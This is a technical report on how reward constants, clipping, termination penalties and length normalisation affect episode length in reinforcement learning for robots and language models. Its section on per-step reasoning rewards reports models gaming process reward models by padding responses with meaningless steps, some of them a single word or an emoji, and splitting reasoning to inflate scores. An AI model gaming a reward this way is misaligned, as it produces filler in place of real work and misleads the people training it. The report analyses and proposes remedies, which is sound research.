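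A direct test would compare the present reward, ordinary penalties, and the same penalties plus a constant of 1.15 per second. If the third version did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the bias rather than the exponential shape.

The robot broke its speed limit 11.6% of the time, and changing the shape of the reward would not have removed the cause. At the permitted 0.25 metres per second, it could cover exactly 2.5 metres in a 10-second episode. That was also the greatest forward distance to a target, so the robot had to speed to reach such a target with time to spare. A larger bias would have increased the penalty for speeding, and the robot might then have given up on the furthest targets.

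### An observer who ends the episode

In the methods so far, the designer writes the constraints and the program calculates the loss. In 2022, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, considered an agent that another party can stop for reasons the agent doesn't know. A passenger might put up with a few unpleasant manoeuvres from a self-driving car and then take over. In their model, the Termination MDP, each action has a hidden cost. The observer adds up these costs and ends the episode at each step with probability

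1/(1 + e^(−(total cost − β))),

where β measures the observer's patience. With β = 6, the probability is 0.25% per step before any costs, 4.7% after a total cost of 3 and 50% after 6. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

Under Constraints as Terminations, a violation puts reward at risk only on the step where it happens, but here the risk persists. After a total cost of 3, an agent that makes no further mistakes has only a 38% chance of lasting another 20 steps. An early mistake therefore reduces expected reward more than a late one, because more of the episode is still at risk.

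The agent sees only whether the observer has stopped it. In TermPG, Tennenholtz and colleagues train several networks to estimate the hidden costs from short stretches of experience, labelled by whether they ended in termination. The agent receives the estimated total cost as an extra input. TermPG also multiplies future value by the estimated probability that the episode will continue, much as Constraints as Terminations multiplies it by 1 − δ. When the networks' estimates differ, TermPG uses the lowest, so that the agent doesn't avoid an action merely because its cost is uncertain.

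They tested the method in a driving game where the agent earned reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked it when the car picked up coins. In another, a model predicted when a human passenger would intervene, based on 512 terminations labelled by five people. They also adapted several small Atari-style games. The table gives average reward over five runs, not counting any penalties added for training:

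| Method | Coins | Human passenger | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Policy gradient with a termination penalty | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| TermPG with a termination penalty | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| TermPG without the changing discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

Removing the changing discount lowered the score in all four of these tasks and in two others, so adjusting the discount to the likelihood of losing future reward helped the agent. A fixed termination penalty was less reliable. It helped ordinary policy gradient with the human passenger but not in Breakout, and it improved TermPG only in Space Invaders.

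Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are compatible, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more. This follows from their assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are zero after termination. If the driving agent lost 0.5 on every step until the passenger took over, it would have a reason to collect coins as fast as possible. Adding a positive constant to each step's reward would make it more careful about coins but might also make it less willing to risk overtaking. The experiments varied the termination penalty but not a constant on every step, so they don't show how large either effect would be.

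## Ways to set the bias, and alternatives to it

If an agent gains by ending episodes early, the designer can reward it for staying, penalise it for leaving, keep the reward from falling below zero, or let episodes continue after a failure. These remedies need different information and fail in different ways:

| Remedy | What it changes | What the designer needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
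| Survival bonus | Every step before termination | The quickest way to quit, the longest time the agent can idle, the highest λ | The agent stands still |
| Clipping at zero | Steps with a negative total | Nothing | Mild and severe penalties look the same |
| Multiplying reward terms | Every step | The largest value of each penalised quantity | One term near zero hides the others |
| Termination penalty | The end of a failed episode | The lowest reward, and how long the agent can go on earning once failure is unavoidable | The agent avoids all risk |
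| Episodes of fixed length | When episodes end | What the agent should do after a failure | The agent does the task in an unwanted way |

### Survival bonuses in simulated walkers

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, measured the effect of the bonus on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. Its standard reward function rewards forward speed, penalizes effort and collisions, and adds a survival bonus of 1 for each step on which the robot has not fallen. They trained the robot ten times with each of three bonuses, 0, 1 and 5, and compared the resulting policies by their reward excluding the bonus. The bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. Without a bonus, the robot had great difficulty discovering a basic gait and tended to fall forwards. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

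A simple model shows why a large bonus favours standing still.

*Derivation.* Suppose standing still pays b on every step forever. Walking pays b + g, but after each step the robot falls with probability p. Standing is worth b/(1 − γ) and walking is worth (b + g)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Walking is better when

p < g(1 − γ)/(γb).

If g = 1, γ = 0.99 and the bonus is 1, walking is better as long as the chance of a fall is below 1% per step. With a bonus of 5, that limit drops to 0.2%. A robot falls more often when it is first learning to walk, so a large bonus can discourage the practice it needs.

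The simulated humanoid in *REvolve* (2024) receives a bonus of 15 per step, while each metre per second of forward speed earns about 3.1. If effort is ignored, walking at 1 metre per second would earn more than standing only if the humanoid fell on fewer than 0.21% of steps. At 5 metres per second, the threshold would be about 1%.

The type of controller also affects whether a robot learns to stand still. If the policy chooses target angles for the joints instead of torques, one constant set of angles can hold the robot upright while it collects the bonus. Reda and colleagues found that this made robots more likely to get stuck standing, especially in Walker2D. To counter this, they started the Walker2D robot in more varied poses for the first 180,000 training steps, then returned to the standard starting pose.

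A bonus that depends on the robot's posture can also fail because the designer set the condition wrongly. *PhySA* (2026), which presents a training method meant to make humanoid robots move more smoothly, took a reward from a standard simulated humanoid and used it on the smaller Unitree G1. The bonus required a height of at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 stands only 0.793 metres tall, so it never received the bonus and lost 10 on every step. With the threshold scaled to 0.61 metres, the robot received the bonus on 94.1% of steps. The method still didn't make the G1's movements significantly smoother, so the wrong threshold was not the only reason for the poor result.

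Changing the other reward terms can also make a bonus too large or too small. Zhang and colleagues kept the same survival bonus when they moved from imitating human motion to following commands, but its size relative to the rest of the reward could have changed.

### A bonus of 0.5 in SoloParkour

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained the four-legged robot Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl. They enforced limits with Constraints as Terminations. The task reward was the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed. They added a survival bonus of 0.5 per step to keep rewards positive and set any negative total to zero.

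A robot earns 0.5 per step for standing still and 1.5 for moving at 1 metre per second as commanded. It still earns 0.2 when sliding backwards at 0.3 metres per second, so clipping matters only when it moves backwards faster than 0.5 metres per second. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 50 for standing still forever and 150 for moving as commanded. Without the 0.5 bonus, a robot that expected to stand still would have a continuation value of zero, so it would lose nothing by breaking constraints.

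The robot still moved with the bonus. In 20 attempts at each task on the real robot, the trained policies succeeded 85% of the time at climbing a step, 70% at leaping a gap and 100% at crawling. Chane-Sane and colleagues didn't compare other constants, so 0.5 may not be the best value. This value also suits a method in which violations scale the reward down, whereas a Lagrangian method with the same task reward would need a larger bias as λ rose.

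### Clipping the reward at zero

Some software for legged robots has an option called "only positive rewards", which replaces a negative total reward with zero at each step. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, a training settings file, turns this option on by default and sets the termination penalty to zero. Clipping the reward this way removes the incentive to end episodes early, and the designer doesn't need to know how negative the reward can get.

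Clipping negative totals to 0 also removes information. Suppose a step has a task reward of 0.5 and a penalty of either 0.8 or 3. The totals are −0.3 and −2.5, and clipping turns both into 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller penalty. Adding a bias of 1 would give 0.7 and −1.5, which preserves the difference between the totals but leaves one of them negative.

*Derivation.* For a reward r, clipping gives

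max(0, r) = r + max(0, −r).

The second term is a bonus equal to the size of the negative total, so the worst steps receive the largest bonus.

Clipping can therefore change which policy is best even when all episodes have the same length, which adding a constant can't do. Suppose a steady gait earns 0.2 on every step, while a jerky one alternates between 1 and −2. Their average rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, but after clipping they are 0.2 and 0.5. The agent earns more with the jerky gait because the clipped reward ignores most of its penalties.

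An untrained robot may also receive zero reward on every step because its penalties always exceed its task reward. Falling then doesn't change its return, so it has no incentive to fall or to stay up. Adding a survival bonus before clipping, as in SoloParkour, reduces this problem. Any termination penalty has to come after clipping, which would otherwise erase it.

In a Lagrangian method, clipping can make the constraint ineffective. In the corridor from earlier, each step to the goal gives a reward of −1, arrival adds 10, and three of the five steps have a cost of 1. Suppose those three steps all come before the last one. If the program clips the penalised reward at zero, the first four steps each give a reward of 0 and the last gives 9, whatever the value of λ. The agent always walks to the goal, and λ keeps rising without changing its behaviour.

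The program could clip the task reward first and then subtract λ times the cost. The goal would then return 9 − 3λ, while the pit and idling would both return zero. The agent would respond to λ again, but it would stop going to the goal once λ exceeded 3.

### Multiplying the terms

A product of non-negative terms can't be negative, so the designer can also multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues, 2021) used this method to teach a two-legged and a four-legged robot to run. The reference motion was that of a weight bouncing on a spring. The reward was a survival term multiplied by an effort term. The survival term was 1 while the robot stayed close to the reference motion and 0 otherwise. The effort term was between 0 and 1 and fell as the robot used more torque and power.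 For example, a robot that stayed close to the reference motion while using 40% of the maximum torque and 30% of the maximum power would earn 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The energy term alone would favour standing still. But the episode ended if the robot's height or speed strayed too far from the reference, so a robot that stopped running would soon lose all future reward. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues could therefore reward survival safely, because the robot could survive only by doing the task. This approach requires a suitable reference motion and the maximum torque and joint speed.

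With multiplication, the size of a penalty depends on the other reward terms. In a task from *HumanoidBench* (2024), a simulated humanoid runs over hurdles, and touching a wall multiplies its reward for that step by 0.1. Touching the wall lowers the reward by 0.72 if the robot would otherwise earn 0.8, but by only 0.09 if it would otherwise earn 0.1. An unskilled robot therefore has much less reason to avoid the wall than a skilled one.

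### How large to make a termination penalty

A designer can apply a termination penalty only to unwanted endings, whereas a reward bias discourages success as well as failure. In the corridor with costs, no bias makes the goal the best choice once λ exceeds 10/3. With a penalty of 10 for entering the pit instead of a bias, the returns at λ = 4 are −7 for the goal, −11 for the pit and −20 for idling, so the agent goes to the goal. In general, the goal is best if the penalty is greater than 3λ − 6 and λ is below 25/3 (about 8.3). When λ is above 25/3, idling is better than going to the goal because it has no cost.

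The lowest reward determines how large the penalty must be to remove the incentive to quit.

*Derivation.* Let r_min be the lowest reward on any step, and suppose it is negative. The agent pays a penalty P one step after its last reward. At that point it receives −P. If it had continued for another n steps and then failed anyway, it would have received at least

r_min(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) − γ^n·P.

This is at least as good as −P, for every n, if

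P ≥ −r_min/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a lowest reward of −0.5 requires a penalty of 50, and a lowest reward of −2 requires 200. In a Lagrangian method, the penalised reward can fall to r_min − λc_max, so the required penalty grows with λ. With r_min = −0.5 and c_max = 1, the required penalty is 350 at λ = 3.

Without discounting, no penalty is large enough to stop an agent that is going to fail anyway from failing early. It receives the same penalty P whether it falls now or later, and falling now avoids the negative rewards in between. Adding a bias of −r_min to the reward at every step would remove this incentive.

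The designer may also want to prevent an agent from taking a reckless action that yields high reward before the agent fails. The penalty then depends on how long the agent can keep collecting reward once failure is unavoidable.

*Derivation.* Suppose a reckless action lets the agent earn at most r_max on each of k steps before it fails. A safe alternative would pay at least r_min on every step forever. The reckless action is certain to be worse if

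P > [r_max(1 − γ^k) − r_min] / [γ^k(1 − γ)].

The table gives the penalty needed at γ = 0.99:

| Steps before failure | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 102 |
| 25 | 29 | 157 |
| 100 | 173 | 446 |

If a robot chooses an action 50 times a second, 25 steps last half a second, which might be how long the robot takes to hit the ground after losing its balance. The designer can estimate this time from recorded falls and doesn't need to allow for a reckless agent that earns the maximum reward throughout a long episode. A bias can reduce the required penalty. Adding 1 to the rewards in the last column changes their range to 0 to 2 and lowers the penalty needed for 25 steps from 157 to 57.

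These bounds assume that the agent always has a safe alternative and never falls by chance. If even a careful robot sometimes falls, a very large penalty can discourage it from moving. With a penalty of 173, a stride that raises the chance of a fall by one percentage point adds at least 1.73 to the expected penalty. If the stride improves the rest of the return by only 1, the robot gets a higher return by standing still, as it does when the survival bonus is too large.

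### Fixed and graded penalties

How a penalty varies with the degree of failure may matter as much as its size. In the experiments in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, agents received −1 per step until they had collected all the data and reached their end positions. One version of the penalty was the same large amount for every unsuccessful run. Another, called a Lagrangian penalty, was proportional to the data left uncollected and to the time the slowest agent would still have needed to reach its end position at full speed.

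In the earlier comparison of step counts, agents finished soonest with the graded penalty (18.08 steps) and took longest with the large fixed one (105.79). A graded penalty gives an agent feedback on its progress toward success. For example, an agent might lose 2 for stopping 2 steps short of its end position and 60 for stopping 60 steps short. Under a fixed penalty of 1,000, it would lose 1,000 in both cases, so moving closer would bring no benefit until it finished. A single very large loss can also cause large errors in the critic. Either effect could explain the poor result with the fixed penalty, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

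The comparison covered ten random seeds and three sets of training settings, so its result doesn't depend on a single lucky run. But it provides little evidence about changing λ during training, because the researchers describe choosing multipliers large enough to make failure worse than success, not adjusting them to meet a cost limit. The agents also couldn't avoid the −1 per step by failing early, because an episode ended only when they succeeded or ran out of time. The average of 105.79 may combine slow successes with failures, which counted as full-length runs.

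### Letting the episode continue after a fall

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the designer doesn't need a bias to discourage the agent from ending episodes early. In *HumanoidBench*, the hurdle task and a reaching task both run for 1,000 steps. The reaching task rewards the robot for keeping its pelvis upright. A robot that falls loses this reward, but the episode continues, so the reward can't encourage the robot to make the episode longer or shorter.

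Letting episodes continue after a robot fails takes extra simulation time. It can also remove a requirement that the designer never wrote into the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Batra and others removed the rule that ended a simulated humanoid's episodes when its body dropped too low. The humanoid immediately fell down and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands off the ground and hardly using its feet. The algorithm was looking for varied gaits, including ones with little foot contact, so the pursuit of speed alone may not explain this result. But under the old rule, the humanoid could not have moved this way for long. A designer who removes such a rule may need to add a reward for being upright or a cost for touching the ground with anything but the feet.

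Adding a termination rule can also change what a score means. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains robots with a separate recovery controller that takes over when the robot leaves a safe range of heights and tilts. Standard HalfCheetah episodes never end early, but in the paper's version an episode ends if the torso moves too far up or down or tilts by more than 90 degrees. PPO routinely scores above 4,800 in the standard version, while no method in the paper's main comparison averaged 4,800 in the modified one.

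### The reward on the last step

Programs also differ in whether they pay the survival bonus on the step that ends the episode. Daneshmand and colleagues used three simulated robots with three different rules:

| Robot | Reward on the step when it falls |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Includes a penalty of 1 |
| Go1 | Zero, because the bonus stops and the program clips the total at zero |
| Ant | The usual bonus of 1, minus penalties for effort and contact |

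*Derivation.* If the program withholds a bonus b on the last of T steps, the return falls by γ^(T−1)·b, just as it would with a termination penalty of b on that step.

Withholding the bonus on the last step usually makes little difference. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step acts as a termination penalty of 99 if the robot receives it on the last step and 100 if it doesn't. At γ = 0.9, the penalties are 9 and 10.

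A bonus on the last step can matter more when that step is the only one rewarded. SafeExplorer gives the learning agent no reward while the recovery controller is in charge. If the controller fails after k steps, the state in which it took over has a value of γ^(k−1) times the reward on the last step. If it succeeds, the value is γ^k·V, where V is the value of the state in which the agent regains control. With Ant's bonus of 1, and ignoring the penalties, failure is worth more than an equally long successful recovery if V is below 1/γ, or about 1.01. This could briefly mislead an agent whose critic starts near zero, but the effect should stop once the agent learns to expect more than one or two further bonuses.

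It also matters when the program ends the episode. By default, LeggedGym-Ex waits 0.1 seconds after a failure before it resets the robot, which is five steps at 50 actions per second. If a designer adds a survival bonus that doesn't depend on posture, a fallen robot will also collect it during those steps.

### Checking a design

Daneshmand and colleagues' reward for the four-legged Go1 robot shows why a designer should calculate what idling earns. The program chooses one speed command for each episode. At each step, the robot earns up to 4 for matching that speed, up to 2 for matching the commanded turning rate, and 1 for staying up.

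*Derivation.* The program draws the forward, sideways and turning parts of the command at random between −0.5 and 0.5. For a robot that doesn't move, each part x reduces the matching reward by a factor of e^(−4x²), which averages 0.747 over that range. Standing still therefore earns, on average,

4 × 0.747² + 2 × 0.747 + 1 = 4.7

per step, before penalties.

Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a motionless Go1 would score about 4,700 minus its penalties for effort and posture. Daneshmand and colleagues set the threshold for success at 4,500, so a robot might reach it, or come close, without walking. Their method averaged 5,509, more than a motionless robot would earn.

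A designer can look for both quitting and idling in three steps:

1. **Calculate the returns of quitting, idling and succeeding at the smallest and largest λ expected in training.** Use the reward that the learning algorithm actually receives, after any clipping or normalisation. In the corridor, a bias of 0.9 makes the goal the best choice at both λ = 0 and λ = 3, and also in between because the limits on the bias change linearly with λ. If no bias works, try a termination penalty for the unwanted endings. Repeat the calculation after any change to the discount factor, the time limit or the robot.

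2. **Log the length of every episode and the reason it ended.** Count falls, successes and time limits separately. If falls come sooner as λ rises, the agent may be quitting. If more episodes reach the time limit while task reward drops, it may be idling. These patterns don't prove the cause. On Go1, for example, CPO had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode but ended up with 0.96. The task reward was never negative, so it gave the robot no reason to fall. But this baseline also normalised its rewards, and if that included subtracting their mean, some of them would have become negative.

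3. **Evaluate the trained policy on the reward without the bias, and report costs and task success separately.** Reda and colleagues removed the survival bonus before comparing their walkers. With the bonus of 5 included, a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would have collected 5,000 from the bonus alone.

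## Language models: ending a response or a task

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The response ends when the model outputs an end-of-text token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the length of the episode therefore depends on the model's policy. Adding a constant to the reward for every token or turn can change which response is best, but adding it once per response cannot.

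### One score for the whole response

Many training programs give each response a single, undiscounted score, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding 5 to every score then raises the return by 5 whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. The program must also add 5 to responses that hit the token limit, or the constant becomes a bonus for finishing before the limit.

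Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the constant before the model learns from it. It samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Adding a constant to every score raises the average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels it, just as subtracting a running mean cancels a reward bias. The standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages stay the same. Multiplying all scores by a positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged. Scores of 1 and 0 therefore train the model exactly as scores of 1 and −0.5 do. With either pair of scores, if two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58.

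A constant b added to the reward for each token does not cancel when the group average is subtracted. A response of T tokens receives bT in total, so the subtraction leaves b times the difference between T and the average length. If b = 0.001 and the group has two responses, of 200 and 600 tokens, the shorter one is left with −0.2 and the longer one with +0.2.

Discounting a single final score also makes episode length matter. *SLEA-RL* (2026), a method for training agents that act over many turns, multiplies the final reward by γ for each remaining turn. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, an early success is worth more than a late one, while a failure is worth 0 whenever it happens. Subtracting 1 from both scores would make success worth 0 and failure −1, so an agent that was likely to fail would gain by prolonging the episode.

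### Why a negative score can lengthen responses

Factors other than the return also affect response length. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four mathematics problems that it never solved. They used PPO without discounting, and every response received a reward of −0.5. Length therefore had no effect on the return, yet the responses grew longer, and the training loss fell as they lengthened.

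Most PPO programs spread the final score over the tokens using generalised advantage estimation, which passes the critic's errors back to earlier tokens and shrinks them by a factor at each step. This factor is usually called λ, but this report writes it as κ to distinguish it from the unrelated Lagrange multiplier. A common value is 0.95.

*Derivation.* Suppose the critic's estimates hardly change until the last token, where the score differs from the estimate by R. A token l places before the last then has an advantage of κ^l·R. Over a long response of T tokens, these advantages add up to about R/(1 − κ), which is 20R when κ = 0.95, so they average about 20R/T per token.

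If R is −0.5, the end-of-text token has an advantage of −0.5, while the token 100 positions before it has an advantage of only −0.003. Training therefore makes the model less likely to end its response at that point but hardly discourages it from continuing. The factor κ acts much like a discount, even though γ is 1. PPO programs also average the loss over the response, so the average penalty per token falls from 0.01 in a 1,000-token response to 0.001 in a 10,000-token response.

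An accurate critic would remove this effect, because it would predict −0.5 throughout and R would be zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic's estimates never quite reach that value, because they start near zero and a penalty on large changes limits how far they move. If they are right, adding 0.5 to every score should remove the pressure on these four problems and adding 1 should reverse it, but they didn't test either.

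They take the falling loss as direct evidence that minimising it made the responses longer. But the formula divides by T, so the loss would fall whatever made the responses longer. The experiment shows that responses can lengthen without any gain in return. It is consistent with their explanation but does not rule out others.

Setting κ to 1 removes the 1/T from their formula. It also lets the critic's errors accumulate in proportion to response length, and they found training much less stable with this setting.

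GRPO gave the opposite result on four unsolvable problems from the same collection. All scores in a group were equal, so every advantage was zero. Responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suspect that the cause was the KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour. If a program sums this penalty over the tokens, the penalty acts as a negative reward bias, and a short response avoids most of it. If the program averages the penalty instead, shortening a response doesn't in itself lower it. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the score's sign, because the algorithm changed as well.

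Problems that the model can sometimes solve had the expected effect. After PPO training on eight such problems, with 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a missing one, the same model's responses became much shorter:

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
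| AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |

These figures come from versions that Fatemi and colleagues selected for short responses and reasonable accuracy, so the figures show what is achievable rather than what a typical run produces.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO has a related bias. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced it to averaging over tokens, which divides each response's contribution by its length.

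Suppose the first token commits the model to a wrong answer of either 100 or 400 tokens, with equal probability, and both answers have an advantage of −1. Without division by response length, training pushes down both first tokens equally, and the model's preference between them doesn't change on average. Dividing by length makes the pushes 0.01 and 0.0025, so the model shifts towards the longer wrong answer. For correct answers the signs reverse, and the model shifts towards the shorter one.

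Dividing by length gives each token of a longer response a smaller weight. Fatemi and colleagues object that length also has another effect, because a longer response adds more terms to the sum. This is true of the total loss, but it doesn't change the weight of each token, and their own theorem about correct responses depends on the same ratio of lengths.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with scores of 1 and 0. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. However, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same pattern with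 a simpler fine-tuning method, in which training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones only.

The bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they inspected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists Dr. GRPO among the standard fixes. Adding a constant to the scores can't correct the bias, because GRPO subtracts the constant before it divides by length.

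### Positive rewards for every reasoning step

A program can also reward each step of the model's reasoning. This recreates the survival bonus, because the model can add as many steps as fit within the token limit.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a *process reward model*, a second network that scores how likely each step is to be correct. They added its scores to the reward for a correct answer and trained a small language model with PPO. The language model learned to write many short, meaningless steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. In one example, filler steps earned between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and the whole response had a return of 146.42. Accuracy was lower than with the reward for correct answers alone.

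One of their remedies, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces positive results with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a good step scored at 0.98 receives 0 and a filler step scored at 0.12 receives −0.38, so padding no longer raises the return. In principle, Clip could also discourage useful steps that the scoring network rates below the threshold. The other remedy, Delta, uses the difference between adjacent steps' scores as the reward, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed over the response, much as potentials do in reward shaping. Both remedies made training more stable.

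Later work found the same problem and tried other ways to limit the total. In *Stop Summation* (2025), training on the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates, while training on an approximation of the lowest score stayed stable for more than 200. Even then, a model trained only on step scores began to exploit them by update 270. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewarded the steps before a response's first error, and the model split its reasoning into more, shorter steps. Not rewarding the last part of the correct section reduced this splitting.

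### An agent that pays for each turn

An *agent* built on a language model works in turns, and in each turn it might run a command or search the web. Designers often subtract some reward for each turn because turns take time and money. Suppose an agent loses 0.05 per turn and receives 1 for success, without discounting, and that it can stop immediately with a total reward of 0.

If a task needs n turns and succeeds with probability p, attempting it returns p − 0.05n on average. Attempting it is better than stopping when p > 0.05n, so a 10-turn task is worth attempting only if the probability of success is above 0.5.

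| Turns needed | No bias | Bias of 0.03 per turn | Bias of 0.05 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p > 0.25 | p > 0.1 | Any chance of success |
| 10 | p > 0.5 | p > 0.2 | Any chance of success |
| 20 | Never | p > 0.4 | Any chance of success |

A bias of 0.05 cancels the per-turn penalty and removes the pressure to quit, but the agent then has no reason to finish in 10 turns instead of 40. With a larger bias, it gets more reward by using every turn it is allowed.

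The threshold depends only on the turns that remain. After six of the ten turns, four penalties remain, so the agent should continue if p exceeds 0.2. The agent may also learn partway through whether the task is solvable. If that takes two turns and 30% of tasks are solvable, the expected return from trying is −0.1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.08, so the task is worth starting even though its chance of success is below 0.5.

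The designer could instead subtract the turn penalty only from successful attempts, so that a failure always returns zero. In a task of fewer than 20 turns, any chance of success is then worth taking, and a quick success still earns more than a slow one. But this rule can favour guessing. A two-turn guess that succeeds half the time returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average, while a careful ten-turn attempt that succeeds 80% of the time returns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

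Recent systems limit their penalties in other ways. *RetroAgent* (2026), in which an agent plans how to synthesise chemicals, subtracts 0.02 for each call to a chemistry model beyond the 20th, up to a total of 0.3. It also gives −1.5 to an agent that never makes a well-formed tool call, so an agent can't avoid a penalty by doing nothing. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) subtracts 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judges unnecessary. If that model mislabelled one in ten necessary calls, the average penalty for a necessary call would be 0.05, as in the example.

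GRPO can make even a tiny per-turn penalty matter. If four attempts at a task all fail, after 2, 6, 10 and 14 turns, a penalty of 0.05 per turn gives them returns of −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.7. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty of 0.0005 per turn would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. Training would reinforce the attempt that gave up soonest. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for length rewards in general and uses plain correct-or-incorrect scores where it can. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, so a small penalty has only a small effect on the advantages.

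### Whether charged agents quit too soon

Fatemi and colleagues predict that a penalty per step could teach a model to end its response early instead of solving the problem, but they didn't test this. The nearest demonstrated case is the image-editing model described earlier, which began to stop too early once researchers added two terms to its reward.

A more direct comparison found no such effect. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two agents on the same games, one with a penalty in its reward and one without. After 100 updates, the penalised agent succeeded more often and used fewer actions per episode (30.3 against 33.8 on one set of test games, and 32.1 against 34.4 on another). It also repeated fewer invalid actions, about 5 per episode instead of 10. The comparison used a single run of each agent and only one penalty, so a larger penalty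 might still have made quitting worthwhile.

Episodes can also get shorter because the agent is improving. *LiteResearcher* (2026) trained a web-research agent without any penalty for length or repetition. The agent's searches became shorter because it stopped repeating futile actions, and its average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70.

Agents can also stop searching without a penalty on each search. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), several cooperating agents received rewards based on the final answer. Between updates 300 and 400, the share of runs with no searches rose from 0.5% to 100%. Exact-match accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and later to 19.2%, although nearly every run now produced an answer. The researchers don't identify which training choice caused this.

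Some designers don't penalize extra steps at all. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, partly because more complex rewards may discourage an agent from trial and error. This reward does not favour efficiency, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites evidence that coding agents stop only after many unnecessary interactions. A hard limit on tool calls is another option, but *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes that it can cut off attempts that would have succeeded.

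### Token budgets enforced by a multiplier

Constrained fine-tuning treats length as the cost in a CMDP. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises the score while keeping the average response within a budget of B tokens. In the basic Lagrangian form, a response of L tokens with score r has a penalised reward of

r − λ(L/B − 1) = r + λ − λL/B.

Every response receives the +λ once, so only the last term, a charge of λ/B per token, affects the choice of length.

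*Derivation.* Suppose half the questions are easy, needing 1,000 tokens for a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, needing 5,000 tokens for a 40% chance. An empty answer scores zero and uses almost no tokens. With B = 2,000, a hard question is worth attempting if 0.4 > 2.5λ, or λ < 0.16, and an easy question is worth attempting if λ < 1.8.

Answering every question would take 3,000 tokens on average. If the model has no shorter way to solve the hard questions, the best policy within the budget answers all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and leaves the rest blank. This happens at λ = 0.16. A limit on average length lets the model save tokens on one question and use them on another, so the blank answers aren't a failure of the optimiser.

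If λ rises above 1.8, blank answers become the best choice for every question. λ should then fall, since the average length is far below the budget. But if the model produces only blanks by then, all responses in a GRPO group have the same score and length, so every advantage is zero and lowering λ doesn't bring the longer answers back.

*LACONIC* warns that the linear penalty drives models towards extremely short responses whenever λ is positive. This arithmetic also predicts shorter responses, but the permanent collapse in the example is only a prediction.

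Other methods remove the reward for being shorter than necessary. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, DAPO penalises only responses beyond a set length, and the penalty grows with the excess. A blank answer then has no length advantage over an answer at the threshold. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), the model gets the reward only if the whole response stays within its budget. A response over the budget earns zero, the same as a blank, so attempting the question is never worse than skipping it. But a model whose responses all exceed the budget would have no reward to learn from, and the method introduces its constraints through a curriculum.

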